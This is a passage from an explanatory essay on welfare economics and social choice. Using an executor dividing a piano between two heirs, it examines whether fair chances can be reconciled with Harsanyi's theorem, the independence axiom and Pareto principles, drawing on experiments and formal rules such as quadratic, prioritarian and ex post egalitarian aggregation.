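Giving up independence can also violate Pareto. Suppose Alice can have either $2,400 for certain or a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and Bob gets nothing in either case. Suppose also that everyone, like many people faced with Allais's choices, prefers the certain $2,400 but would rather have a 33/68 chance of $2,500 than an even chance of $2,400. An observer who is equally likely to be Alice or Bob faces the second pair of chances, and so prefers the gamble. Society therefore gives Alice the gamble, although she prefers the certain money and Bob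 is indifferent. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, given their axioms, Pareto conditions strong enough to exclude such cases are essentially equivalent to independence.

Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, keeps strong Pareto but allows people to dislike unknown odds. They might, for example, prefer betting on a fair coin to betting on one with an unknown bias. Their preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, respect state dominance, and satisfy independence when the odds are known. For each person, there is also a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference. If society's preferences are of the same type, everyone must maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and society must maximise a weighted sum of their expected utilities. Aggregation under these conditions is therefore impossible if even one person dislikes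 unknown odds.

A taste for fair tosses departs further from expected utility than anything Zuber allows, because it violates both state dominance and independence with known odds. Zuber lists giving up state dominance for society as one way out, but notes that this brings back the problem of consistency over time. Another is to weaken Pareto, but the versions Zuber reviews generally still lead to weighted sums, so they don't solve the fairness problem.

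### Writing the toss into the outcome

The main way to keep the axioms is Broome's, which is to count the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome. Let A* be the outcome in which Alice wins the piano in a fair toss, and B* the one in which Bob does. Suppose the toss removes the unfairness for which the heirs deducted 0.6.

| | A | B | A* | B* | Toss (½A* + ½B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
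| Bob's utility | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both heirs now maximise expected utility and still prefer the toss to A and B, as does an executor who adds up their utilities. The toss is no better than A* or B*, so these preferences don't violate independence, and Machina's mother has no reason to toss again once one of her children has won fairly.

Karni gets a similar result by making the procedure part of the social state, so people's utilities depend on both who gets what and how the choice was made. Society's concern for fair procedures then comes entirely from its members. If neither heir minds how the executor decides, society gains nothing from the coin toss.

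A label such as "after a fair toss" doesn't explain why the toss matters. Stefánsson and Bradley's *Counterfactual Desirability* (2017) allows the value of what happens to depend on what would have happened otherwise. If the executor tosses a coin and it lands heads, Alice gets the piano, but Bob would have got it on tails. If the executor gives the piano to Alice without a toss, she would have got it however the coin had landed. Stefánsson and Bradley extend the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to cover such facts, and show that someone who cares about them can still choose whatever is most desirable by Jeffrey's standard. Stefánsson (2015) argues that common intuitions about fair chances come from this dependence on what could have been.

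In *How valuable are chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) identify chance neutrality as the assumption that these intuitions contradict. A person is chance neutral if, once they know that Alice has the piano, they don't care what her chance of getting it was. Anyone who is chance neutral, and whose confidence in an event matches its known chance, must value a lottery at the average value of its prizes. They think that rationality doesn't require this averaging, and infer that it doesn't require chance neutrality either. A defender of independence will instead start from the claim that rationality requires chance neutrality, and infer that it requires averaging. But they then have to tell Bob that, now that Alice has the piano, it shouldn't matter to anyone whether he ever had a chance.

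### Too many outcomes and impossible lotteries

If adding "after a fair toss" to an outcome's description makes it a different outcome, it is hard to see what addition wouldn't. Allais's gambler can say that getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400 is worse than getting nothing when every option was a gamble. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can say that having A instead of B is a different outcome from having A instead of C. With enough such distinctions, independence and transitivity no longer rule out any pattern of choices.

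Broome responds by counting two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Bob has a reasonable complaint if he never had a chance at the piano, so A and A* are different. He has no reasonable complaint about the date on the coin, so the date doesn't create a new outcome. The axioms now rule out some preferences again, but we have to decide which differences it can be rational to care about before we can tell whether anyone has violated them. We therefore can't use independence to settle whether lost chances matter, because we have to answer that question before we can apply it.

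Redescription also requires people to rank lotteries that can't exist. The VNM axioms cover every lottery over the outcomes, including one that yields A* for certain. That lottery is impossible, because if Alice was certain to get the piano, the toss she won wasn't fair. A 90 per cent chance of A* and a 10 per cent chance of B* is impossible for the same reason. The lottery ½A + ½B is also impossible, because it would use a fair toss to choose between outcomes in which an heir gets the piano without one.

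These gaps leave some utilities undetermined. We found Alice's utility for the sale by asking which gamble she would exchange for it. But every possible lottery that includes A* gives the same probability to B*, so her choices determine only the sum of her utilities for the two. The table gives her 1 and 0, but 0.7 and 0.3 would fit her choices equally well, and so would 2 and −1. The gaps also affect the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, which compares lotteries that start with equal probabilities on all outcomes and then raise some and lower others. The probabilities of A* and B* will usually differ in these lotteries, which makes them impossible.

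People may be able to have preferences about impossible situations, but the executor would have no choices to learn them from. Jeffrey's theory, which Stefánsson and Bradley build on, avoids much of this difficulty because it assigns values to propositions and doesn't require a lottery for every combination of outcomes and probabilities. But the proof of Harsanyi's theorem relies on those lotteries, so it can't be used in Jeffrey's theory without changes.

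### What people do when they can share chances

Economists test how much people care about fair chances by using versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide something with a passive stranger. If only one of them can win the prize, deciders who care only about results should keep every chance of winning for themselves, because someone will end up with nothing either way. Deciders who care only about chances should share as much when only one person can win as when both can.

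Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *'Give me a chance!' An experiment in social decision under risk*, studied 128 people in Amsterdam, some as deciders and the rest as their passive partners. Each decider had ten tokens to divide. In the first version, each token was worth a tenth of a prize. In the second, each token gave its holder a 10 per cent chance of winning the whole prize, with a separate die for each person, so both could win. In the third, a single die decided between them, so exactly one person won. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, included the same three versions in a study at the University of Maryland, with 76 deciders, 100 tokens each and a $10 prize.

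| Average number of tokens given away | Krawczyk and Le Lec (of 10) | Brock and colleagues (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain amounts | 2.43 | 21.1 |
| Separate chances, both can win | 1.98 | 16.3 |
| Only one can win | 1.34 | 18.2 |

The Amsterdam figures are for a €20 prize and cover only the 35 deciders who gave something away in at least one game where the amounts were certain. About half of the deciders there were completely selfish. The Maryland figures include everyone.

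The 35 deciders in Amsterdam shared chances even when only one person could win, which a concern for results alone can't explain. But they shared less in that case than when both could win, so they weren't concerned with chances alone either. Krawczyk and Le Lec classified 32 per cent of them as clearly concerned with chances and 15 per cent with results. Another 25 per cent fitted both descriptions, mostly because they gave so little, and 28 per cent fitted neither.

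In the Maryland game with one winner, 33 of the 76 deciders gave the stranger some chance, and 12 chose exactly even odds. Deciders didn't give significantly more or less than in the game with certain amounts, but giving fell from 21.1 tokens to 15.6 when the decider kept a certain amount and only the stranger's payment depended on chance. Brock and colleagues concluded that people care about results as well as chances.

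In a comment published in 2016, Krawczyk and Le Lec offered two other explanations for that drop. Deciders who dislike risk may think that a 1 per cent chance of $10 is worth less to a stranger than ten cents, and so see less point in giving up ten cents to provide it. Freundt and Lange (2017) likewise note that models based on expected payments assume people are neutral about risk. Alternatively, deciders may have given less because the strangers learned only what they were paid and couldn't tell a mean decider from bad luck. In Amsterdam, the strangers did learn what the decider had chosen, so deciders couldn't pass off meanness as bad luck. But as Krawczyk and Le Lec acknowledge, this gave deciders a reason to hand over a token or two for appearances.

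Other experiments also find a large minority who share chances. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, cites one by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni in which 60 people could take a euro, give it to the Red Cross or let a 50-50 lottery decide. A quarter chose the lottery. In rural Uganda, Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2024), in *Risk Taking With Social Consequences*, asked people to choose lotteries for themselves and a partner, and found that the social consequences influenced most people's choices.

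If 12 people in 76 would choose even odds over a certain win, only about one pair in forty would consist of two such people. The deciders were playing against strangers for small prizes, so brothers and sisters might favour a toss more often, but unanimous support for one is probably uncommon among people competing for something. Violations of independence seem much more common. An expected-utility maximiser who can choose any division of the chances will keep them all or give them all away, unless they are exactly indifferent, which is rare. So most of the 33 people in Maryland who gave the stranger a chance probably don't satisfy Harsanyi's premise.

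### A model with both concerns

Saito begins with two brothers, one of whom has found a single ticket to the Super Bowl. He can go to the game secretly and feel guilty, or tell his brother and toss a coin for the ticket. In Saito's model, he values a lottery at

δ × U(expected shares) + (1 − δ) × (the expected value of U for the final shares),

where U is Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about equal opportunity compared with equal results. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the penalty be 0.6 whichever brother is ahead. Keeping the ticket is then worth 0.4. The toss is worth 0.5 by expected shares and −0.1 by final shares, so its overall value is 0.5δ − 0.1(1 − δ) = 0.6δ − 0.1. He tosses the coin if δ is more than 5/6.

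With δ = 0.9, for example, the toss is worth 0.44. If his brother has the same preferences, both prefer the toss to either result, and no social ordering over who gets the ticket can satisfy both independence and ex ante Pareto. In Saito's model, the brothers' preferences satisfy only the part of independence that covers mixing two lotteries with an outcome that gives everybody the same.

The model can explain why some people share chances when only one person can win, and why more of them might share when both can. It doesn't explain so well how much they share. As the brother gives up more of his chance of the single ticket, the value of the lottery changes at a constant rate until the odds are even, so his best choice is to keep the whole chance or share it equally. But in the Maryland game with one winner, 45 per cent of the people who gave anything gave less than half.

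A person with both concerns is also harder to represent in any sum of utilities. Fudenberg and Levine prove that such a person's preferences about their own gambles must depend on what happens to other people. Suppose Alice would rather she and Bob win or lose together than have only one of them win, and she doesn't care which side of the coin produces which result. If Bob wins on tails, Alice prefers to win on tails too. If her preferences about her own gambles didn't depend on Bob's, she would still prefer to win on tails when Bob wins on heads. But she would actually prefer heads in that case, because then they would win or lose together. So the executor can't ask Alice what an even chance of the piano is worth to her without also telling her what Bob gets when she wins and when she loses.

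## Social rules that reward equal chances

Now suppose that Alice and Bob care only about getting the piano, and that each of them maximises expected utility. The executor can then follow their unanimous preferences and still prefer the coin toss, as long as she gives up independence for her own ranking. The usual way to do this is to work out each person's expected utility first, then apply a function f that favours equality, and add up the results:

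value of p = f(EU₁(p)) + … + f(EUₙ(p)).

If f is increasing, the value rises whenever everyone's prospects improve, so the rule satisfies ex ante Pareto. If f is also strictly concave, so each further unit adds less than the one before, equal prospects score higher than unequal ones with the same total. With the square root as f, giving the piano to Alice scores √1 + √0 = 1, and the toss scores √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41. If the executor instead took square roots within each outcome and then averaged, A, B and the toss would all score 1.

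Many other functions of people's expected utilities would also favour the toss. Economists have narrowed them down by looking for axioms weaker than independence.

### The quadratic rule

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals, together with strong Pareto and continuity. The social ordering is still complete and transitive, but two conditions replace independence:

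- Mixture symmetry: if p ~ q, then αp + (1−α)q ~ (1−α)p + αq for every α between 0 and 1.
- Randomisation preference: if p ~ q, and one person strictly prefers p while another strictly prefers q, then ½p + ½q ≻ p.

The first condition makes a lottery with a two-thirds chance for Alice as good as one with a two-thirds chance for Bob. The second makes the fair toss better than either gift. Together, the two conditions make the fair toss better than every other lottery between A and B.

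Epstein and Segal prove that a social ordering satisfies all these conditions exactly when some quadratic function W of people's expected utilities represents it. W must be strictly increasing, and the point halfway between two different but equally good points must always be better than either. One direction of the proof takes a single line. If u and v are two lists of expected utilities and W is quadratic, then

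W(αu + (1−α)v) − W((1−α)u + αv) = (2α − 1)[W(u) − W(v)],

so when u and v are equally good, the two mixtures are too.

The simplest version for two people, which treats them alike, is

W = λ(a² + b²) + 2ab, with 0 ≤ λ < 1,

where a and b are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities on scales that contain no negative numbers. Giving the piano to Alice scores λ and the toss scores (1 + λ)/2, which is always more. If λ were 1, W would be (a + b)² and would rank everything by the total, as Harsanyi does. At the other extreme, λ = 0 ranks everything by the product ab. The product ignores any gain to Bob while Alice's expected utility is zero, so it satisfies strong Pareto only if everyone's scale starts above zero.

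The theorem relies heavily on mixture symmetry, which the square-root rule violates. A and a compromise that gives each heir 0.25 both score 1, but a lottery between them scores about 1.12 with a one-third chance of A and about 1.15 with a two-thirds chance. Epstein and Segal argue that a preference of this kind shows bias, because the executor has already judged that the competing claims balance. Their argument is convincing for A and B, which mirror each other. It is less convincing for A and the compromise, because these options are quite different in kind and the square-root formula treats the heirs alike.

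Epstein and Segal also examine what their rule requires after a toss. In their example, adapted here to the piano, the aunt also leaves two equal sums of money. The piano is worth 10 to either heir, one sum is worth 2 and both sums together are worth 3. An executor who maximises the product will toss for the piano and give each heir one sum, so each expects 5 + 2 = 7 and the product is 49.

If Alice wins and the executor then applies the product afresh, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving Bob both sums scores 10 × 3 = 30, so she would compensate Bob. But if she had planned to compensate the loser, each heir would have expected only 6.5, rather than 7. To stay consistent, she has to include what would have happened if Bob had won, when Alice would have had 2 and Bob 12. She therefore maximises (a + 2)(b + 12), where a and b are the utilities Alice and Bob get now that Alice has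 won. The plan scores 14 × 14 = 196 and compensation scores 12 × 15 = 180, so she keeps to the plan. In effect, she now gives extra weight to Alice because Alice would have done badly if Bob had won.

Epstein and Segal use the same device to answer Harsanyi's great lottery of life. If surgeons could swap organs between people at no cost or risk, society could respond to a kidney failure by leaving things as they are or by drawing lots to decide who must take the failed kidney. A utilitarian is indifferent between the two. Epstein and Segal's planner, judging from before the illness, thinks that the illness was already a fair draw and that a second one would make things worse. But their theorem doesn't determine the point from which the planner should judge, or the weights to start with. A planner who started after the illness with equal weights, and was indifferent about who had the failed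 kidney, would hold the draw.

### Transforming each person's expected utility

The sum at the start of this section is a special case of a rule that Grant and colleagues derive for Harsanyi's impartial observer. The observer ranks a lottery p by

z₁φ₁(U₁(p)) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ(p)),

where zᵢ is the chance of being person i, Uᵢ(p) is that person's expected utility, and φᵢ is an increasing function that can differ from person to person. They call this generalised utilitarianism. It follows from the three axioms we met with the great lottery of life: the observer accepts each person's own preferences over life chances, those preferences satisfy independence, and the observer satisfies independence for accidents of birth. They also assume that whenever one person prefers p to q, somebody else prefers q to p. The observer prefers real life chances to accidents of birth exactly when every φᵢ is concave,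 and finds them equivalent exactly when every φᵢ is a straight line, which brings back Harsanyi's rule.

Because the functions can differ, the rule can also allow for different attitudes to risk. Suppose the observer is indifferent between being Alice with the piano and Bob with it, and between being Alice without it and Bob without it. Harsanyi's observer must then be indifferent between facing the toss as Alice and facing it as Bob. But if Alice doesn't mind gambles and Bob hates them, it seems reasonable to prefer facing the toss as Alice, and generalised utilitarianism allows this.

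The three axioms also allow the opposite of Diamond's judgement. Grant and colleagues describe a society in which everyone strongly dislikes risk but the observer hardly minds it. The observer might then want people to know their fates from birth, and so prefer giving the piano to one heir outright to tossing a coin for it. With φ(u) = u² for both heirs and equal chances of being either, the gift scores ½ and the toss only ¼. The axioms therefore permit a concern with fair chances but don't require it; that takes the added preference for life chances.

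### Ranks and minimums

Ma and Safra also drop independence, but as we saw, their conditions lead back to total utility. The piano example shows why. They treat accidents of birth and life chances as equivalent, so an even chance of being either heir when Alice gets the piano is as good as facing the coin toss knowing one will be Alice, or knowing one will be Bob. Facing the toss without knowing which heir one will be must then be equally good, so tossing a coin for the piano is exactly as good as giving it to Alice.

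Ma and Safra's list of rules that strictly favour fair procedures includes generalised utilitarianism with strictly concave functions and a rank-dependent rule. The rank-dependent rule orders people's expected utilities and gives more weight to the lower ones, for example ¾ to the lower of two and ¼ to the higher. Maximin puts all the weight on the lowest. It satisfies weak Pareto but not strong Pareto, because a gain to the better-off heir alone makes no difference. Breaking ties by comparing the next-lowest expected utilities makes the rule satisfy strong Pareto but violate continuity.

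The table scores the options for the piano. The last column shows how much can be sacrificed for equality under each rule. It is based on a draw that gives both heirs the same chance of the piano and otherwise destroys it. The number listed is the chance each heir must have for the draw to be as good as giving the piano to Alice.

| Rule | Gift to Alice (1, 0) | Toss (½, ½) | Sale (0.6, 0.7) | Equal chance that matches the gift |
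|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Quadratic, λ = ½ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.41 |
| Sum of square roots | 1 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 0.25 |
| Rank weights ¾ and ¼ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0 |

Maximin and the product would allow a draw with a 98 per cent chance of destroying the piano, as long as each heir had a 1 per cent chance of getting it. The executor would never need such a draw when she could toss a coin, but she might face a similar one if fair procedures were very wasteful.

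All the rules that favour the toss, except the product, require more comparisons between people than the total does. Adding 1 to all of Bob's utilities doesn't change how the total ranks the options, but under the square-root rule it would make the gift to Alice score 2 and the toss only 1.93. Epstein and Segal therefore interpret their symmetric formula by assuming that it makes sense to call one person twice as well off as another. The product needs a zero point for each person but no common unit.

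The rules in every row have another limitation. They use only expected utilities, so they would rank a dealer's offer worth exactly 0.5 to each heir for certain as equal to the toss, although the toss is bound to leave one heir with nothing. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, credit this objection to the economist Marc Fleurbaey.

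### The couple who might move to California

The researcher Scott Garrabrant enthusiastically defends multiplying people's utilities in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of posts on LessWrong. The title refers to a family of methods that maximise a geometric average, found by multiplying numbers and taking a root, where standard theory would maximise an ordinary average. For a group, the method calculates each person's expected utility as usual and then multiplies the results, raising each to a power if some people should count for more.

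Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is also an 80 per cent chance that Bob will be offered a job in California, which he would like best of all and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They have to decide what to do if the offer doesn't come. We can give Alice utilities of 1 for Atlanta and 0.5 for the other two places, and Bob utilities of 0.1 for Atlanta, 0.5 for Boston and 1 for California.

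| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.492 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

If California is out of the question, the rule ranks Boston above Atlanta. If there is an 80 per cent chance of California, with Boston or Atlanta as the fallback, the rule ranks Atlanta above Boston, because Bob already does so well from the chance of California that the rule favours Alice. This violates independence, since both fallback plans include the same chance of California. A weighted sum of utilities chooses Boston in both cases if Bob's weight is more than 1.25 times Alice's, and Atlanta in both if it is less.

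The obvious objection is a money pump. Suppose the couple choose Atlanta as their fallback, the job offer doesn't come, and somebody offers to let them move to Boston for a penny. If they compare 0.25 with 0.10, they pay, and end up with a plan they could have had for nothing. Garrabrant replies that they will refuse, because they chose Atlanta as part of a policy that was good for Bob overall, and they don't discard the policy when his luck turns out badly. Garrabrant takes this further than Machina's mother does. Even if the couple had been sure of California and never discussed a fallback, they could ask which one they would have chosen in advance, and move to Atlanta.

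This saves the couple the penny, but Bob may well feel cheated, because he is about to live in a city he dislikes because of a job he didn't get. One could answer that he had a four-in-five chance of getting it, but then the choice of city depends on when the couple set their policy. With these utilities, Atlanta is the better fallback only if the chance of California is more than one in three. If the chance was 10 per cent a month ago, a policy chosen then would have made Boston the fallback. Garrabrant argues that the couple should keep to their policy, but his reply doesn't specify which month's policy that is.

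The threshold is also a problem for a different objection, that the couple need not violate independence if they follow Broome and treat "Atlanta after losing the California job" as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", with its own utility. Whether they prefer Atlanta after losing the job depends on how likely the job was, so the outcomes would have to include the odds as well. We have seen that such outcomes create lotteries that can't exist.

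One might object instead that a couple isn't an agent and so has no preferences that could be irrational. The product would then be a procedure that two people have agreed to use, and a procedure need not satisfy independence. This prevents the money pump only if the procedure includes a rule against reopening the question. It also means giving up Garrabrant's more ambitious claim that the independence axiom is wrong as a standard of rationality.

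The ranking also depends on where we set each person's zero point. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by 10, every product grows tenfold and the ranking stays the same. If we instead add 1 to each of them, Atlanta scores 1.1 and Boston 0.75, so Atlanta wins even when California is impossible. The Nash bargaining solution, the version of this rule used in bargaining theory, sets each person's zero at what they would get without an agreement.

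### One choice at a time

In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen warned that an AI that adds its own concern for equality risks making a choice that everyone opposes. This is true if the AI satisfies the VNM axioms. The rules in this section avoid this risk in any single choice, because they never rank a lottery above one that gives everyone a higher expected utility. But over several choices, they can leave everyone worse off.

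Suppose the aunt also owned a cottage. Renting it out is worth 1 to each heir. If one heir lives in it instead, that heir gets 4 and the other gets 0. A clause in the deeds bars one of the heirs from owning it, and until a lawyer reads the clause, each heir is equally likely to be the one barred.

| Rule, applied after the lawyer reports | If Alice is barred | If Bob is barred | Alice expects | Bob expects |
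|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Rent it out | Rent it out | 1 | 1 |
| Total | Give it to Bob | Give it to Alice | 2 | 2 |

Before the lawyer reports, both heirs would rather have an executor who maximises total utility. Maximin's choice looks fair whatever the lawyer reports, but it halves the utility each heir could have expected. Allowing lotteries doesn't change that choice, since any chance of giving the cottage to one heir lowers the other's prospects. Maximising the product of their utilities does a little better. The eligible heir gets a one-in-three chance of the cottage, which is otherwise rented out, so each heir's expected utility before the report is 4/3.

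Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, proves that the sum at the start of this section has this problem for any strictly concave function f. A fair coin decides which of two choices the planner will face. In each, she can leave both people with a utility of 1, or take δ from one and give the other δ + ε. The person who would lose in one choice would gain in the other. Since f is strictly concave, there are positive values of δ and ε for which the loss counts for more than the gain, so she refuses the transfer in either case. But accepting whichever transfer came up would have raised each person's expected utility, before the coin toss, by ε/2.

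Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, shows that a rule must be utilitarian if it always selects a Pareto-optimal result and satisfies a linearity condition under which it makes no difference whether society decides before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Anyone who favours equal prospects and wants to keep Pareto optimality must therefore accept that the timing of the decision matters.

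### Applying the rule to whole policies

The natural reply is that the executor should choose a policy for the cottage before she hears from the lawyer. "Give it to whoever is eligible" gives each heir an expected utility of 2, and "rent it out whatever happens" gives each 1. Maximin, the product and the square-root rule all choose the first policy. The criticism therefore affects only people who apply these rules to one choice at a time, but applying them to policies has several requirements.

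The executor has to know which choices might arise and how likely each is. She also needs a starting point, and Gustafsson argues that any starting point is arbitrary. If each planner starts from their own first choice, the problem returns when Alice would make one of the two choices and Bob the other, because neither has a policy that covers both. Starting from the beginning of time would coordinate everybody, but many people might never have existed, and it isn't clear they had any expected utility then.

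If the lawyer then reports that Alice is barred, the policy requires the executor to give Bob the cottage and leave Alice with nothing, even though the executor could give each of them 1. Gustafsson thinks this goes against the idea behind the rule, which was to give priority to people who are worse off. He argues that earlier expectations no longer matter once we know how chance turned out. This objection is strong against someone who cares about the worse off, but weaker against an executor who cares about fair chances, because she already believes that a chance can matter after someone has lost it, and Alice had the same chance as Bob.

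The executor is closer to Harsanyi than she might expect. Her policy is on the Pareto frontier, so it maximises some weighted sum of expected utilities. If everyone accepts the same probabilities, the weighted sum for a policy is the average of the weighted sums for the choices it contains. She can therefore carry out her policy by maximising the same weighted sum in every choice, except where there are ties. For the cottage, the weights are equal, and giving it to the eligible heir yields a sum of 4, compared with 2 for renting it out.

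The couple's policy works in the same way. With weights of 0.82 on Alice's utility and 0.6 on Bob's, the weighted sum is 1.01 for California, 0.88 for Atlanta and 0.71 for Boston. A couple who maximised this sum would take the job if it came and otherwise move to Atlanta. The product rule sets the weights from each person's prospects at the start, giving more weight to the person whose prospects are worse. Once the weights are set, the couple behave like expected-utility maximisers.

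The difference remains when outcomes tie. The piano is a tie at equal weights, so the weighted sum permits the toss without recommending it. Wei Dai made this point in the comments on Mennen's post, noting that fairness can favour an outcome on a flat part of the frontier. Another commenter proposed tossing the coin first and then handing control to an agent that satisfies the VNM axioms and has the utility function the coin selected. Dai agreed that this would technically work, but found it unsatisfying because the people would have had to choose the odds themselves, and the agent would not have the preference that led them to toss the coin. This matters little if the executor only needs a decision about the piano, but she can't hand her view of fairness over to such an agent and expect it to choose fair odds the next time.

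## Social rules that reward equal outcomes

If an executor flips a coin to decide which of two heirs gets a piano, one heir will end up without it. If she minds that more than unequal chances, she can give each outcome a value that falls as the heirs' utilities move apart, and rank lotteries by their expected value. Economists call this approach ex post egalitarianism. It satisfies all four VNM axioms, so by Harsanyi's theorem, unless her values are a weighted sum of the heirs' utilities, she will sometimes go against what both of them want.

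Suppose she has three options. She can toss a coin for the piano. She can put it into an auction that is equally likely to bring each heir a full piano's worth or leave both with nothing. Or she can accept a dealer's offer worth 0.45 to each. We assume the heirs' utility scales are comparable, so 0.45 means the same for both.

| | Heads | Tails | Each heir expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss | Alice 1, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 1 | 0.5 |
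| Auction | Both 1 | Both 0 | 0.5 |
| Dealer's offer | Both 0.45 | Both 0.45 | 0.45 |

A simple way to favour equality is to add the square roots of the heirs' utilities within each outcome, and then take the expected value. The toss scores 1 however the coin lands. The auction scores 2 or 0, so it also averages 1. The offer scores 2√0.45, or about 1.34. The executor therefore takes the offer, although both heirs would prefer the toss.

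An egalitarian might welcome that result, but the rule also ranks the offer above the auction, even though both heirs prefer the auction and it leaves them equal whatever happens. The rule rejects the auction because the square roots make the executor more cautious than either heir, not because of inequality. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, called this kind of violation of Pareto "extreme and hard to justify", and proposed a rule that avoids it.

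### The equally distributed equivalent

The equally distributed equivalent of an outcome is the utility level that would make an outcome just as good if everybody had it. With an increasing function f that favours equality, one formula for it is

e(u₁, …, uₙ) = f⁻¹([f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ)]/n).

If f is the square root, we average the square roots of the heirs' utilities and then square the result. When one heir has utility 1 and the other has 0, the average root is 0.5 and the equivalent is 0.25. When both have the same utility, the equivalent is that utility.

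Fleurbaey's rule ranks lotteries by the expected value of e. This is 0.25 for the toss, 0.5 for the auction (½ × 1 + ½ × 0), and 0.45 for the offer. The executor now prefers the auction to the offer, as the heirs do, but still prefers the offer to the toss.

The rule keeps two parts of the Pareto principle. If everyone is better off in one sure outcome than in another, society prefers it. And if two lotteries each leave everyone equally well off however chance turns out, society prefers whichever one everyone prefers. Together with state dominance and continuity, these conditions are enough to derive the rule:

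1. Take any lottery and replace each of its outcomes with one in which everybody has that outcome's equivalent.
2. Each new outcome is exactly as good as the old one, so by state dominance the new lottery is as good as the original.
3. The new lottery leaves everyone equal whatever happens, so society must follow people's own preferences about it. They rank it by its expected utility, which is the expected value of e.

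Society maximises an expected value even though the proof does not assume independence. Adding up utilities also satisfies the conditions, since e can be the plain average.

Rank weights of ¾ on the worse-off heir and ¼ on the better-off heir, applied within each outcome, also give 0.25 for the toss, but they respect people's own preferences in more cases than square roots do. Suppose Alice could exchange a certain 4 for an even chance of 7.2 or 1, while Bob has 1 either way. The exchange raises Alice's expected utility, Bob loses nothing, and she never falls behind him. It is still worse under the square-root rule, because the expected equivalent falls from 2.25 to about 2.20. Rank weights favor the exchange because Alice's utility always has a weight of at least ¼. Fleurbaey proves that a continuous and impartial rule must use rank weights if it satisfies state dominance and also respects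 strong Pareto wherever chance can't reverse who is ahead of whom.

### Agreement that depends on not knowing who will lose

Fleurbaey asks us to imagine a change in the climate that will either help people near the poles and hurt people near the equator, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution will be much worse than before. But a planner who looks only at people's prospects considers the change harmless, because everyone's expected utility stays the same as long as nobody knows which regions will suffer.

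Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, use this thought to argue against ex ante Pareto. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them with one of her two medicines. The first leaves both children with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second leaves one child with perfect sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each child is equally likely to get perfect sight. The second medicine therefore gives each child an expected utility of 0.825.

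Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which child would do badly, she would rightly choose the equal medicine. (The square-root rule isn't egalitarian enough to support this choice, since it gives the unequal result a value of 0.816, but rank weights of ¾ and ¼ do support it, giving 0.74.) Teresa doesn't know which child it will be, but she knows that she would choose the equal medicine whether it were Adam or Bill, so by state dominance she should choose it now.

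It seems Teresa could defend the risky medicine by telling each child that she did the best she could for him, given what she knew. A guardian looking after that child alone, with the same information, would have made the same choice. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the guardian's approval counts for little because it depends on ignorance. If Teresa knew that Bill would do badly and his guardian didn't, she couldn't justify the risky medicine to Bill by citing the guardian's approval. If she didn't know who would do badly but could find out without giving anything up, she ought to. Here she can't find out, but she knows that one of two fully informed guardians would object.

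This goes further than the usual objection to spurious unanimity, which Mongin (2017) applies mainly to cases where people disagree about the odds. Adam's and Bill's guardians agree about the odds and differ only in which result they want.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* says it is also unclear whom ex ante Pareto covers. Bob has an even chance of getting the piano, but "whoever loses the toss" also refers to one of the heirs, and that person is certain to get nothing. If the principle applies only when an option is better for everyone under every such description, the toss doesn't meet that condition when compared with the dealer's offer, and the executor can accept the offer without violating the principle.

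A defender of ex ante Pareto can reply that the executor who takes the offer has made both heirs' prospects worse. She says she is protecting the loser, but until the coin lands, Alice and Bob are equally likely to lose, and each would decline the protection. Nor is not knowing the result enough reason to reject a gamble. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa could give him the risky medicine, even though she might regret it once she knew the result. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept this, because in that case she can't tell in advance which medicine she would choose with full information.

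The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that 0.8 for both children is better than 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. Someone who adds up utilities rejects that assumption and has no reason to override the guardians. The argument shows that anyone who cares about equal outcomes and accepts state dominance has to give up ex ante Pareto, but not that we should care about equal outcomes.

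Whether this settles the executor's choice depends on her role. If Adam and Bill were adults who asked for the risky medicine, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would still let Teresa refuse, because the medicine is hers and refusing doesn't take away any choice they have a right to make. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve grant that an agent whom both people have appointed to serve their interests may have good reason to do what both prefer. An executor dividing the heirs' own inheritance looks more like such an agent than like Teresa.

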